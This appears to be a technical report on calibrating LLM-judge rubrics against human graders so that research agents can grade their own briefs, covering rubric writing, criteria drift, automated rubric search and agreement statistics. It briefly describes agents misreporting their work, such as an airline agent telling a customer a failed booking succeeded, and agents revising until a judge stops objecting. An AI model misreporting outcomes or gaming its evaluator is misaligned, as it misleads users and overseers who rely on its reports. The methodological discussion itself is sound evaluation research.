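# Calibrating LLM-judged rubrics against human graders so that AI agents can evaluate their own work

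## What it means for an agent to grade itself by a calibrated rubric

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a code editor. Grading by a calibrated rubric is a way to decide whether the agent's work is good enough to deliver without a person reading it first. A language model, called the judge, grades the work against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Before anyone relies on the judge, human graders mark a sample of the same work, and the developers measure how closely the judge agrees with them. If they agree closely enough, the agent may use the judge's verdicts to check and correct its later work. The open question is under what conditions a pass from the judge can replace a pass from a person.

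### Work without an automatic test

Some agents' work, such as software, can be graded by running tests instead of using a judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) advises teams to use such code-based checks wherever they can. Research reports have no such test. A market scan and a scientific review need different standards of completeness, experts may disagree on whether a synthesis covers enough, and the web pages behind a report keep changing. Long, open-ended answers also leave more room for mistakes.

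People can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) spent more than 2,800 hours of human labour on the 101 research questions and grading criteria in *ResearchRubrics*, or nearly 28 hours a question. A team does that work once, but graders have to read every new answer. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 short research briefs a week and a careful reader needs half an hour to check each one against its sources. Checking them all would take 500 hours a week, the full working time of about a dozen people.

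### The terms, and a rubric for research briefs

The running example is an agent of this sort that receives an assignment, searches the web and writes a one-page brief with quoted sources. The set-up comes from *Outcomes*, an Anthropic tutorial by Nowicki and Bhat (2026), where the assignment is a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars.

The brief is the output the agent delivers at the end. The trajectory is the full record of how the agent produced it, including every search, every page the tools returned, and the output itself. The distinction matters because an output can contain false claims about what the agent did. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says in its final message that it has booked a flight, when the airline's database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only that message cannot tell that the claim is false.

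A rubric consists of criteria, and the judge decides each one separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, distinguish binary criteria (met or unmet), ordinal criteria (a position on an ordered scale) and nominal criteria (one of several unordered categories, such as too short, adequate or too long). The rubric for the briefs uses only binary ones:

| Criterion | The judge marks it as met if |
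|---|---|
| Coverage | every topic in the assignment has a section, and the section contains a specific fact (for construction costs, a range in dollars) |
| Sources open | every cited address leads directly to a readable page; copies on other sites do not count |
| Quotations match | every quoted passage appears word for word on the cited page |
| Quotations support | every quoted passage backs the particular claim that cites it |
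| Company figures | any profit or loss comes from the company's annual or quarterly report to the regulator, not from a press release or news article |
| Synthesis | the brief draws a conclusion from its sources taken together and does more than list their findings |

The first five items adapt Nowicki and Bhat's rubric, and the last adapts one of the six categories into which Sharma and colleagues sort their criteria. Some items leave much more room for opinion than others. A few lines of code could check whether a quotation matches, but two careful readers may well disagree about whether it supports the claim, or whether a closing paragraph is a synthesis. Most of the difficulty in matching a judge to human graders will probably come from the items that leave more room for opinion.

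A rubric also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. One common choice is a weighted score. Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight between −5 and 5. Negative weights penalise faults, and weights of ±4 or ±5 mark mandatory items. Rao and Callison-Burch add the weights of all criteria that apply to the work, including penalties, divide by the sum of the positive weights, and keep the result between 0 and 1. With six equal weights, a brief whose only fault is a quotation that does not support its claim would score 5/6, or 0.83. That is a high score for a brief with a misleading citation, so in the running example a brief passes only if it meets all six criteria.

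The judge is the language model that applies the rubric, and it may be the same model as the agent. In Nowicki and Bhat's system, it is the same model with the same tools, but it starts with a fresh context that contains the rubric and the brief and none of the writer's reasoning. Anthropic still calls this self-evaluation in *Define outcomes*, the documentation for the product that runs this loop. An agent grading itself therefore means that the agent and judge together evaluate the work without a human reviewer, even if the judging is separate from the writing.

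A human grader knows what readers of the briefs need and decides whether a brief, or a single criterion, passes. The developers measure the judge against this decision, which is called the reference label. When two graders disagree, they usually discuss the case and settle on one label.

### From a first sample to self-grading

The rubric in the table is precise but still uncalibrated, because nobody has compared the judge's verdicts with anyone else's. Calibration takes several steps.

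The agent first writes a batch of briefs, say 50, on the kind of assignment it will meet in use. People grade them and write down their reasons. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, a guide to the company's own tool for testing agents, makes the written reasons compulsory. A comment like "accurate, but gives no timeline" helps with revising the rubric because it points to a missing criterion, whereas "pretty good" doesn't help. The tool can also hide the AI grades from the people grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) suggests how much that matters. When a person's choice differed from that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgment. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Graders who see the judge's verdict first will agree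 with it more than they otherwise would, so the measured agreement will overstate how well the judge matches independent human grading.

The team writes the rubric from the graders' reasons. If a grader fails a brief because its figure for a company's losses comes from a press release, that complaint can become the "company figures" criterion. The judge then applies the draft rubric to the same 50 briefs, and the team looks at the cases where judge and graders differ. The wording may be vague, or the judge may be consistently lenient on one item. The team revises the rubric and repeats the comparison. Microsoft tells its users to expect several rounds.

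By then the rubric has been corrected so many times using those 50 briefs that agreement on them proves little. The team needs a held-out set of human-graded work that wasn't used to write or revise the rubric. An article on evaluation in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, also recommends dividing the graded data, so that the judge is tested on unfamiliar work and can't succeed by memorising answers. Microsoft's guide is less strict. It advises users to keep the same test cases from round to round, stop at an alignment of typically 75 to 90% or higher, and try fresh cases "eventually". But 85% alignment on cases used to shape the rubric is weaker evidence than 85% on new ones.

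In the running example, the agent writes 200 more briefs, and both the human graders and the judge grade every one. The team uses these briefs as the calibration set, to measure the judge's errors. They are also held out, because none of them influenced the rubric. A false pass is a brief that the judge passes but people fail, and a false fail is the reverse. The team summarises both kinds of error in an agreement statistic and compares it with a threshold chosen beforehand. If the judge misses the threshold, the team revises the rubric and must then collect new held-out briefs, because it will have learned from the old ones.

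If the judge meets the threshold, the agent can start to grade itself, and nobody reads its brief before it goes out. The agent writes the brief and the judge applies the rubric. The agent then receives a list of the criteria it failed, revises the brief, and submits it again.

At that point the team has calibrated a rubric together with a particular judge and a particular kind of task. Another model can reach different verdicts with the same rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, apply the same 931 criteria to research reports from three commercial systems. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. Reports by OpenAI's system met 62% of the weighted criteria according to one judge and 77% according to the other. A team that changes its judge, even for a newer and better model, has to measure agreement with human graders again.

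### Benchmarks, training and acceptance

Whether a gap of 15 points matters depends on what the judge is for. Rao and Callison-Burch were running a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. Both judges ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, though Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant under only one judge. A benchmark averages over many outputs, so scattered errors partly cancel, and a judge that is too strict with every system doesn't change the ranking. Sharma and colleagues use a judge this way to report that even the leading research agents satisfy less than 68% of their criteria.

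Developers can also use a judge's score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model's better attempts so that it produces more like them. For a long time, the dependable rewards came from tasks with a checkable answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the method to tasks without such an answer by using a rubric's score as the reward. The older method is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, of weight 1, which the response meets if it matches the known answer or passes the test. In training, the judge's consistent errors do more harm than its random ones because the model learns whatever the judge consistently rewards, such as a confident tone.

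Here the judge is used for acceptance, which means deciding whether one piece of work is finished. If it accepts a brief with a misquoted source, its correct decisions on other briefs don't help that brief's reader. A fixed pass mark is also sensitive to shifts in the judge's scores that would leave a ranking unchanged. With a pass mark of 70%, the average score of OpenAI's reports would fail under one of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges and pass under the other. So a judge with a good record on a leaderboard may still be unfit to accept work. Acceptance also shares a weakness with training, because the agent sees the judge's objections and keeps revising until they stop.

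### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Anthropic advises developers to calibrate LLM judges closely with human experts, so that model grades differ little from human grades. A rubric is calibrated in the same sense when a model using it gives grades that agree with people's.

Statisticians use "calibrated" in a different sense. A forecaster is calibrated if events she predicts with 90% confidence happen about 90% of the time. Similarly, a judge is calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right.

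A judge can agree with human graders without reporting accurate confidence, or report accurate confidence without agreeing with them often. A judge that agrees with the graders on 190 of the 200 briefs but reports 60% confidence each time gives good verdicts, but its confidence figures are useless because they are far below its 95% agreement rate. Another judge might report the same confidence and agree on only 120 briefs. Its confidence would match its 60% agreement rate exactly, but it would be wrong too often and should not be allowed to approve briefs. Confidence that matches accuracy is valuable when a team wants to accept the judge's more confident verdicts and send the doubtful briefs to a person.

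Rao and Callison-Burch use "few-shot calibration" to mean placing a few graded examples in the judge's instructions. This is meant to bring the judge's grades closer to those of human graders, but the judge still needs to be tested on held-out work.

### From one overall score to separate criteria

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) in 2023, when they wanted a cheaper substitute for human opinions of chatbots. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

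The result made the method respectable, but it concerns choosing the better of two answers, whereas an agent grading itself must decide whether a single answer is good enough. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure, so the vote would not show when a more appealing answer had won despite being less accurate.

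Later work split the single measure into parts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys this change, using terms from the study of school grading, where rubrics began. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy, separately. An atomic rubric consists of statements that are either true or false of the work, so the judge decides whether each one is true instead of rating the work by degree. The rubric for the briefs is close to atomic, although "synthesis" does not fit that description well.

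Rao and Callison-Burch go further and put each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that a good impression on one criterion cannot affect the verdict on the next. With separate verdicts, the agent can see what to repair, and developers can find the criterion on which a judge fails. In a trial on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, their judge classified the length of responses correctly 81% of the time, but it caught 70% of the responses that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long.

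## Building the rubric from agent outputs and graders' comments

The team starts building the rubric from the first 50 research briefs and the graders' comments on them. If the team asked graders what makes a good brief before showing them any, they would probably give general answers such as "accurate", "clear" and "well sourced". These are hard to apply and leave out faults that nobody has thought of yet.

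### Choosing and grading the first outputs

The first batch needs enough bad briefs for the team to learn what failure looks like. If 47 of the 50 are good, the team has only three examples. To get more, it can give the agent harder assignments or add briefs from an older version of the agent. Borderline briefs are especially useful because they show where graders separate passing work from failing work. Microsoft recommends adding edge cases and complex scenarios when the test cases are too similar. The team can't use a batch with extra failures to estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use, but it only needs the batch to write the rubric.

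The mix of assignments used to build a rubric also matters. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for coding agents from records of real use. Bug fixes made up 13.8% of the coding requests whose type they could label, compared with 67.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. A rubric based only on bug fixes would have missed most of what these users wanted.

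Each grader then reads the briefs alone, without seeing the judge's grades, and passes or fails each one, giving a reason. Microsoft tells graders to use an absolute standard instead of comparing answers, and to ignore whether their grade would make the agent pass. Graders should not see each other's verdicts either. If two of them talk before grading, the team cannot find out how much they would have disagreed.

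The reasons graders give need to be specific. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin et al., 2025) asked annotators to say which parts of an agent's behaviour were good or bad, and to avoid general remarks about how well it had solved the task. Annotators needed less than five minutes per trajectory. Writing a concrete comment is much easier than writing a rubric, so a team can collect comments from people who use the briefs but have never designed an evaluation.

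### One comment becomes a criterion

Suppose a brief claims that fast-charging stations lose money in most American cities and supports this with a quote about stations in one city. A grader fails the brief and writes, "The quote is real, but it only covers one city. I couldn't repeat this claim to a client."

The grader notes that the quotation is genuine but supports a much smaller claim than the brief makes. The "quotations match" criterion already covers whether a quotation is genuine. No criterion yet covers whether it supports the brief's claim, so the team drafts "Quotations are relevant to the brief's claims."

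Suppose the graders failed ten of the 50 briefs for this kind of fault. The judge applies the draft criterion and passes eight of the ten. Its explanations show that it accepts any quotation on the same subject as the claim, which is a fair reading of "relevant". The team rewrites the criterion to tell the judge to note the place, period and group that the claim and the passage each cover before it decides. Now the judge catches nine of the ten, but it also fails four briefs that the graders had passed. Those four had rounded a figure or converted it from euros to dollars, so the team writes a third version that allows both.

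| Version | Wording | Errors on the 50 briefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quotations are relevant to the brief's claims | 8 false passes, 0 false fails |
| 2 | Every quoted passage backs the particular claim that cites it. First write down the place, period and group that each one covers | 1 false pass, 4 false fails |
| 3 | As version 2. A passage that covers less than the claim does not back it. Rounding and currency conversion are acceptable. Altered wording belongs under "quotations match" | 1 false pass, 0 false fails |

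The remaining disagreement may be the grader's mistake. Before changing the label or the wording, the team can show the brief to another grader who hasn't seen either verdict. The team doesn't use the 200 briefs in the calibration set while building the rubric.

### Giving the rewriting to a model

Microsoft's tool, part of Copilot Studio, uses a language model to rewrite the rubric, which people did in the example. The judge grades every answer from 1 to 5 and explains each grade. People grade the same answers, give their reasons, and mark some answers as good or bad examples. When the user selects "Refine Rubric", the model receives the current rubric, both sets of grades and reasons, and the marked examples. It then clarifies vague wording, makes the description of each grade more specific, removes contradictions, and adds examples.

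Microsoft suggests revising the rubric according to the direction, pattern and size of the disagreements between the judge and human graders. If the judge consistently grades higher than people, the rubric may not separate the grades clearly enough. If it goes wrong on one type of answer, it may be misreading one criterion. A gap of one point needs a small correction, and a gap of two or more needs a major clarification. The first round of revision should deal with the largest patterns, the second should add examples for edge cases, and the third should adjust the wording. If alignment stops improving, one possible cause is inconsistent human grading, and Microsoft recommends grading the cases again.

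This procedure is quick and needs little expertise, but the model may change several parts of the rubric at once, which makes it hard to know which change helped. Microsoft advises saving early versions under new names, since overwriting a rubric destroys the old text. A person should also read each new version, because a rubric can match the grades better for reasons that no grader would accept. The marked examples come from the same test cases that the tool uses to measure alignment, so the judge may already have seen people's judgments of some of those cases.

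### Grouping comments into metrics

In Microsoft's method, the user starts with a rubric. Zhu and colleagues instead have language models derive the criteria, which they call metrics, from only agent trajectories and graders' comments.

First, a model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to something the agent did. For example, one user praised an agent for producing a consistent travel plan but complained that it froze near the end, which gives one positive point and one negative point. Most comments yield one or two points.

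A second model groups similar behaviour. For example, the complaint about freezing belongs with another user's praise for an agent that ran a script quickly, because both concern responsiveness. Each group becomes a metric with a definition and lists of good and bad examples. Zhu and colleagues first tried a standard statistical clustering method, but it mostly grouped comments by task rather than behaviour.

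The researchers then check the metrics against the comments. A judge marks each trajectory as good, bad or not applicable on every metric, and another model compares these marks with the comments. Coverage is the share of points in the comments that match one of the judge's marks. Redundancy is the share of the judge's marks that match nothing in the comments. The researchers generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics, keep those within one percentage point of the best coverage, and choose the least redundant. They repeat the search around that number of metrics until the result stops changing.

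The best metrics covered 88% of the points in people's comments on two sets of web-browsing tasks, and 60% on simulated social conversations, where the tasks varied more. Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on comments that weren't used to create the metrics, so about 80 commented trajectories were enough to produce metrics that also fit new comments on the same kind of task.

The metrics were also more specific than some that experts had written. In one web-browsing benchmark, the developers had put 44% of failures under "navigation stuck", whereas Zhu and colleagues obtained separate metrics for recovering from errors, avoiding repeated steps, navigating accurately and dealing with access barriers. However, their method missed failures in which the agent misread what was on the screen, which made up a quarter of the failures in the original analysis. Their annotators could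 not comment on these misreadings because they saw the trajectories only as text. Similarly, graders who read the briefs without opening the sources would never complain about a misleading quotation.

Coverage and redundancy are weaker evidence of whether a judge can decide which work to accept. If a grader stops reading after one fatal error, the judge may correctly find a second error, which is then counted as redundant. A metric can also cover a complaint without showing how serious the fault is. A team that wants to use the judge to accept or reject briefs still has to compare its verdicts with the graders' passes and fails.

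### Criteria drift

People change their standards as they grade, although this report has so far treated their verdicts as fixed. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They studied nine practitioners who used a tool to grade a model's outputs and build automatic checks from the grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen, so the practitioners could not have written a complete list beforehand.

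Drift in the graders' standards can make an accurate judge look inaccurate. Suppose graders pass the first 20 briefs, then notice that a later brief took a company's losses from a press release. From then on, they fail every brief with that fault. If five of the first 20 also have it, those five are still labeled as passes. The judge, which now applies the "company figures" criterion, fails all five, and the team counts five false fails. The judge is right by the graders' current standard, but a team that trusted the early labels would loosen a sound criterion.

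The simplest protection is to treat the first two dozen or so verdicts as practice. After adding or changing a criterion, graders regrade the earlier briefs. The team can record which version of the rubric each label was based on, and give graders the briefs in different orders so that the early ones are not all of one type.

The team should also settle the rubric's wording before anyone grades the 200 briefs in the calibration set. Graders may still find a new kind of fault in those briefs, so it helps to collect an overall pass or fail as well as a verdict on each criterion. If a brief meets all six criteria but a grader would not give it to a reader, the grader should fail it overall and explain why. The judge's pass then correctly counts as a false pass, because in use the brief would have reached a reader.

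### Fixing the human labels before tuning the judge

Shi and colleagues define the human grading standard separately from the judge's instructions. They first analysed people's written reasons for preferring one piece of code to another. People cited missing or incomplete functions in 58.5% of the reasons and problems running the program in 33.8%. Experts used these concerns to define 11 dimensions of quality, each graded 0, 1 or 2.

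Two annotators with at least two years' experience in software development then graded the same work independently and explained each grade. The team compared their explanations, clarified the rubric where the annotators had interpreted it differently, and had them grade again. Once the human rubric was settled, a third annotator reviewed the work and both sets of grades and explanations, then assigned the final reference labels.

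The researchers then gave the judge the human rubric, but its grades did not match the reference labels well enough. Over several rounds, they revised the judge's instructions without changing the dimensions, weights or human labels. The human rubric could be brief because experienced developers know whether a defect is serious. The judge needed more detail about what evidence to inspect, how severe a defect had to be to lower the grade, and which dimension it belonged to. For example, the code behind a button shows that someone has written the function, but the judge must press the button to find out whether it works.

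Keeping the human labels fixed prevents a subtle form of cheating, in which a team reconsiders only the labels the judge disagrees with. If the team does this often enough, the labels move towards the judge's and agreement rises even though the judge hasn't improved. Fixed labels also let people keep using a short rubric while the judge follows a longer one.

Despite the careful procedure, the judge agreed only weakly with the reference labels. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The judge's weighted average kappa across the dimensions was 0.173. On the coarser question of whether the work was usable at all, the judge matched people 93.0% of the time. These figures cover 56 pieces of work, apparently the same ones the team used to tune the judge's instructions, so agreement might be lower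 on new work.

The human labels may be part of the problem. The team revised the rubric until it judged the two annotators' agreement to be high, yet their average kappa was 0.341, and on readability it was zero. A judge can't match a distinction that people don't draw consistently, so a team would do better to redefine or drop such a dimension than to keep rewriting the judge's instructions.

### Searching for the best-matching text

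A computer can also search through possible rubrics and keep the one that best reproduces the labels. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) present one such method, RubricForge, in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They tested it on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The search starts with a competent general-purpose rubric. In each round, the judge applies a rubric to four trajectories with known outcomes. A model then reads the cases the judge got wrong, along with the correct outcomes, and writes a new rubric. It is instructed to describe evidence visible in the trajectory, so that the rubric doesn't simply record the answers. The researchers score promising versions on a separate validation set and keep the best one. The judge model stays the same throughout.

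On τ-bench, agreement on the 26 validation trajectories rose from 0.654 (17 correct verdicts) to 0.769 (20 correct verdicts). The final rubric's five criteria covered the customer's identity, the order details, the customer's request, tool use and clear communication.

The researchers then compared it with the original rubric on 62 new trajectories, of which 10 were successes and 52 were failures.

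| Result on 62 new trajectories | Original rubric | RubricForge | Fail everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly passed, of 52 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Successes wrongly failed, of 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Overall agreement | 0.726 | 0.774 | 0.839 |

The false-pass rate fell by one third, from 0.173 to 0.115, though Quinn and colleagues describe the fall as roughly half. The fall comes from three trajectories, the only ones on which the two judges differed. If neither rubric were better, all three differences would still favour the same rubric about one time in four. The gain in overall agreement is therefore not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, the new rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

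Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, since a false fail only leads to another attempt. That is reasonable up to a point, but a judge that failed everything would have no false passes, and on these 62 trajectories it would also have had the highest agreement. With either rubric, the judge rejected eight of the ten successful trajectories, so an agent that relied on it would keep changing work that was already correct.

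In one of the three trajectories that the new rubric caught, an airline agent tried to book a flight, received an error because the payment did not add up, and told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge correctly failed the trajectory, but the main criterion it cited was about confirming the customer's identity, which had nothing to do with the payment. A correct verdict for the wrong reason does no harm in a benchmark, but an agent revising its work based on the judge's reasons would try to fix the identity check instead of the failed booking.

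The researchers also removed each criterion in turn. False passes rose from six to seven without the criterion about fulfilling the request, and fell to five without the one about using tools. Removing any of the other three changed neither figure in the table. This kind of search can leave criteria in the rubric that sound sensible but have no measurable effect, at least on a test this small.

The experiment has two more limits for anyone building a rubric for research briefs. The judge, which also served as the agent, had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might benefit more or less from the search. The labels came from the simulated environments, which could check whether the final database or purchase was correct. Labels for briefs would have to come from people, so the search would also fit the rubric to the graders' inconsistencies.

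### Separate calls and missing evidence

The team also has to decide whether the judge should assess all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch use one call per criterion, based on earlier research. They tested their judge without random ordering of answer options and, separately, without examples, but they did not test it without separate calls. With 1,000 briefs a week and six criteria, the judge makes 6,000 calls each time it grades the full set.

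Using separate calls also affects how the criteria should be worded. A judge given only "quotations support" has no record that another call has already failed the same passage under "quotations match". The agent may therefore receive two complaints about one fault unless each criterion specifies what it does not cover. Shi and colleagues included such limits in their judge's instructions for the same reason.

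A criterion also needs an instruction for what to do when evidence is missing. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The system can then skip the criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or count it as failed. Skipping may be fair when comparing many systems, but it is dangerous when deciding whether to accept a brief, because the brief could pass when the judge was unable to open its sources. For the briefs, it is safer to withhold a pass and tell the agent that the evidence was missing rather than that the claim was wrong.

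Some criteria will remain harder to judge than others, whatever the arrangement. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges on research reports, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough detail. A "synthesis" criterion is therefore likely to need more rounds of revision than a "coverage" criterion.

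### Weights and examples

Comments show what graders notice, but counting them doesn't show how much each issue matters. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, untrustworthy data and useful extra features each appeared in 10.8% of people's reasons, but their experts gave untrustworthy data a weight of 7.5% and extra features 2.5%. Misleading quotations may likewise be rare in the briefs, but one may still be serious enough to fail a brief.

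A team can also estimate weights from overall grades. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with university students' answers to four chemistry questions, for which human graders had marked 27 yes-or-no criteria and given total scores. They used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the totals. For three of the four questions, these weights accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. This method works well when graders follow a points system, but it would be less informative for the briefs, where one serious fault is enough for a fail.

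Adding graded examples to the judge's instructions sometimes helps. On 819 decisions from the chemistry data, five examples raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but introducing 32 new errors. A smaller model that other researchers had trained directly on the human grades reached 86.8%, so with enough human labels, training a dedicated grader may work better than improving the instructions.

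Other results are less favourable. In tests on synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for one judge and 2.7 for another, but raised it by 2.1 for a third. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Accuracy varied much more between judges, from 19.4% to 60.4% under the same settings. In Quinn and colleagues' experiment, adding four labelled trajectories to the general rubric raised false passes from 9 to 17 out of 52.

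Examples that illustrate one criterion may help more than examples that show a whole piece of work. When Zhu and colleagues removed the examples of good and bad behaviour from their metrics, coverage fell by up to 30% on one dataset. An example for "quotations support" could be just a claim, a passage and a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the verdicts in their examples, because four passes and one fail could bias the judge towards passing work. The examples must come from the first 50 briefs, never from the calibration set.

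### Removing criteria that add little

A rubric tends to grow, since every new complaint can become another criterion. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical way to shorten it. The method first checks whether several judge models apply a criterion consistently, then measures how much that criterion helps distinguish between systems.

Some earlier methods kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every output. This rule discards good criteria along with bad ones. If each of K judges has a chance ε of making an error on each of M outputs, a yes-or-no criterion survives with probability [(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M. For three judges who are each wrong 10% of the time and ten outputs, that is about 4%. Chen, Sun and colleagues instead estimate how often the judges agree as (number of unanimous outputs + 1) / (number of outputs + 2), and keep the criterion if the estimate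 exceeds a chosen minimum. If all judges agree on 46 of 50 outputs, the estimate is 47/52, or 0.90. On one benchmark with human labels, this filter raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.743.

The filter itself uses no human labels. Judges may all wrongly accept a quotation because it is on the right subject. The researchers acknowledge that a good criterion must be graded consistently, but that consistent grading does not show that experts would endorse it. They add that with only two judges, the method provides no independent check on the criterion.

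The second step uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for choosing exam questions. It assigns each system an ability θ and each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. The probability P that a system meets the criterion is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), and the information the criterion provides is a²P(1 − P). The information is greatest when the system has an even chance of meeting the criterion. With a = 1, a criterion that a system meets half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it meets 98% of the time provides about 0.02.

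The method adds criteria one at a time and gives less weight to new information where the chosen criteria already provide plenty. On one group of financial tasks, Chen and colleagues found that the method needed 49 criteria to reach their target correlation with the ranking from the full set of criteria, while random selection needed 131.

That is a large saving for a benchmark, but the same rule could damage a rubric used for acceptance. Suppose the agent's sources open in 98% of briefs. The criterion "Sources open" would then barely help distinguish better versions of the agent from worse ones, so the method would tend to drop it. But readers of the other 2% of briefs couldn't check them. For acceptance, the team should keep a rarely failed criterion if the fault is serious, and use item response theory only to find criteria that duplicate one another.

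### Rubrics that models write unaided

Models can split comments, group them and revise the wording, but a rubric that a model writes without graders may be less reliable for judging research briefs. GER-Eval, a framework for testing this approach, has language models design their own criteria and then grade with them. The models produced understandable criteria that suited the task, and each applied its own criteria consistently. Their grading became less reliable on factual and knowledge-intensive material, which is what a research brief contains.

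A model's draft can still save time. It would probably include coverage, working sources and accurate quotations, leaving graders free to look for less obvious faults. It might not include the rule about company figures, which depends on what the readers of these briefs will accept as evidence. Selection, as in Chen, Sun and colleagues' method, cannot recover a dimension of quality that none of the generator's criteria covers. The team would find the missing rule only when a grader failed a brief that met every criterion in the draft.

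## Measuring agreement between the judge and human graders

Once the team settles the rubric's wording, the human graders and the judge each grade the 200 briefs in the calibration set. Suppose the human graders pass 160 briefs and fail 40. The judge passes 150 of the 160 they passed, but also 20 of the 40 they failed.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 150 | 20 | 170 |
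| Judge fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

"Good" and "bad" here mean only that the graders passed or failed the brief. Every measure of agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts is calculated from these four counts, but some measures make this judge look much better than others do.

### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of briefs on which the judge and the graders reach the same verdict. Here it is (150 + 20) / 200, or 85%.

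The 85% agreement is only five points above what a judge would get by passing every brief without reading it. It also doesn't show that 20 of the 30 disagreements are false passes and 10 are false fails.

A judge's overall rate of agreement with human graders isn't enough to predict how often it will pass failed attempts. The judge for WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its developers' own test. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that the same judge passed at least 45% of failed attempts on a newer benchmark. The two tests used different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other.

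### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement we would expect if the judge handed out its 170 passes and 30 fails at random. The judge and the graders would then both pass a brief with probability 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and both fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. So p_e is 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

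Kappa also depends on how many of the briefs are bad. Suppose the agent improves and people fail only 10 of 200 briefs. If the judge still passes 94% of the good briefs and half of the bad ones, agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.33. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports the same problem when one grade made up most of the ratings. Chance agreement was nearly as high as observed agreement, so small changes in either could change kappa a lot, even pushing it below zero.

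For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose test sets are deliberately uneven, omits kappa and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two categories, PABAK is 2p_o − 1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two pass rates. For the 200 briefs, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.79, but the judge that passes everything would score 0.60 and 0.76. A team that switched to these coefficients because its kappa looked low could approve a judge that never rejects anything.

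Kappa and percentage agreement should also cover the same cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The best judge had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out. The paper attributes the gap to chance, but its estimate of chance agreement, about one third, would give a kappa of 0.77.

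### Separating false passes from false fails

To see which way the judge errs, the team looks at the good and bad briefs separately:

- Sensitivity = good briefs passed / all good briefs = 150/160 = 0.94
- Specificity = bad briefs failed / all bad briefs = 20/40 = 0.50
- False-pass rate = bad briefs passed / all bad briefs = 20/40 = 0.50

The false-pass rate is 1 minus the specificity. Sensitivity, specificity and the false-pass rate don't change just because the agent produces more or fewer bad briefs, but they can change if the faults become easier or harder to spot. Studies of rule violations often count a violation as the positive case, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

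Many teams prefer a single number, and a common choice is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. Each F1 score is 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of briefs that both the judge and the graders put in that category, and E is the total number of disagreements. The F1 score is 300/330 = 0.91 for passes and 40/70 = 0.57 for fails, so macro-F1 is 0.74. The weaker result on bad briefs lowers the average, but the average doesn't show where the weakness is.

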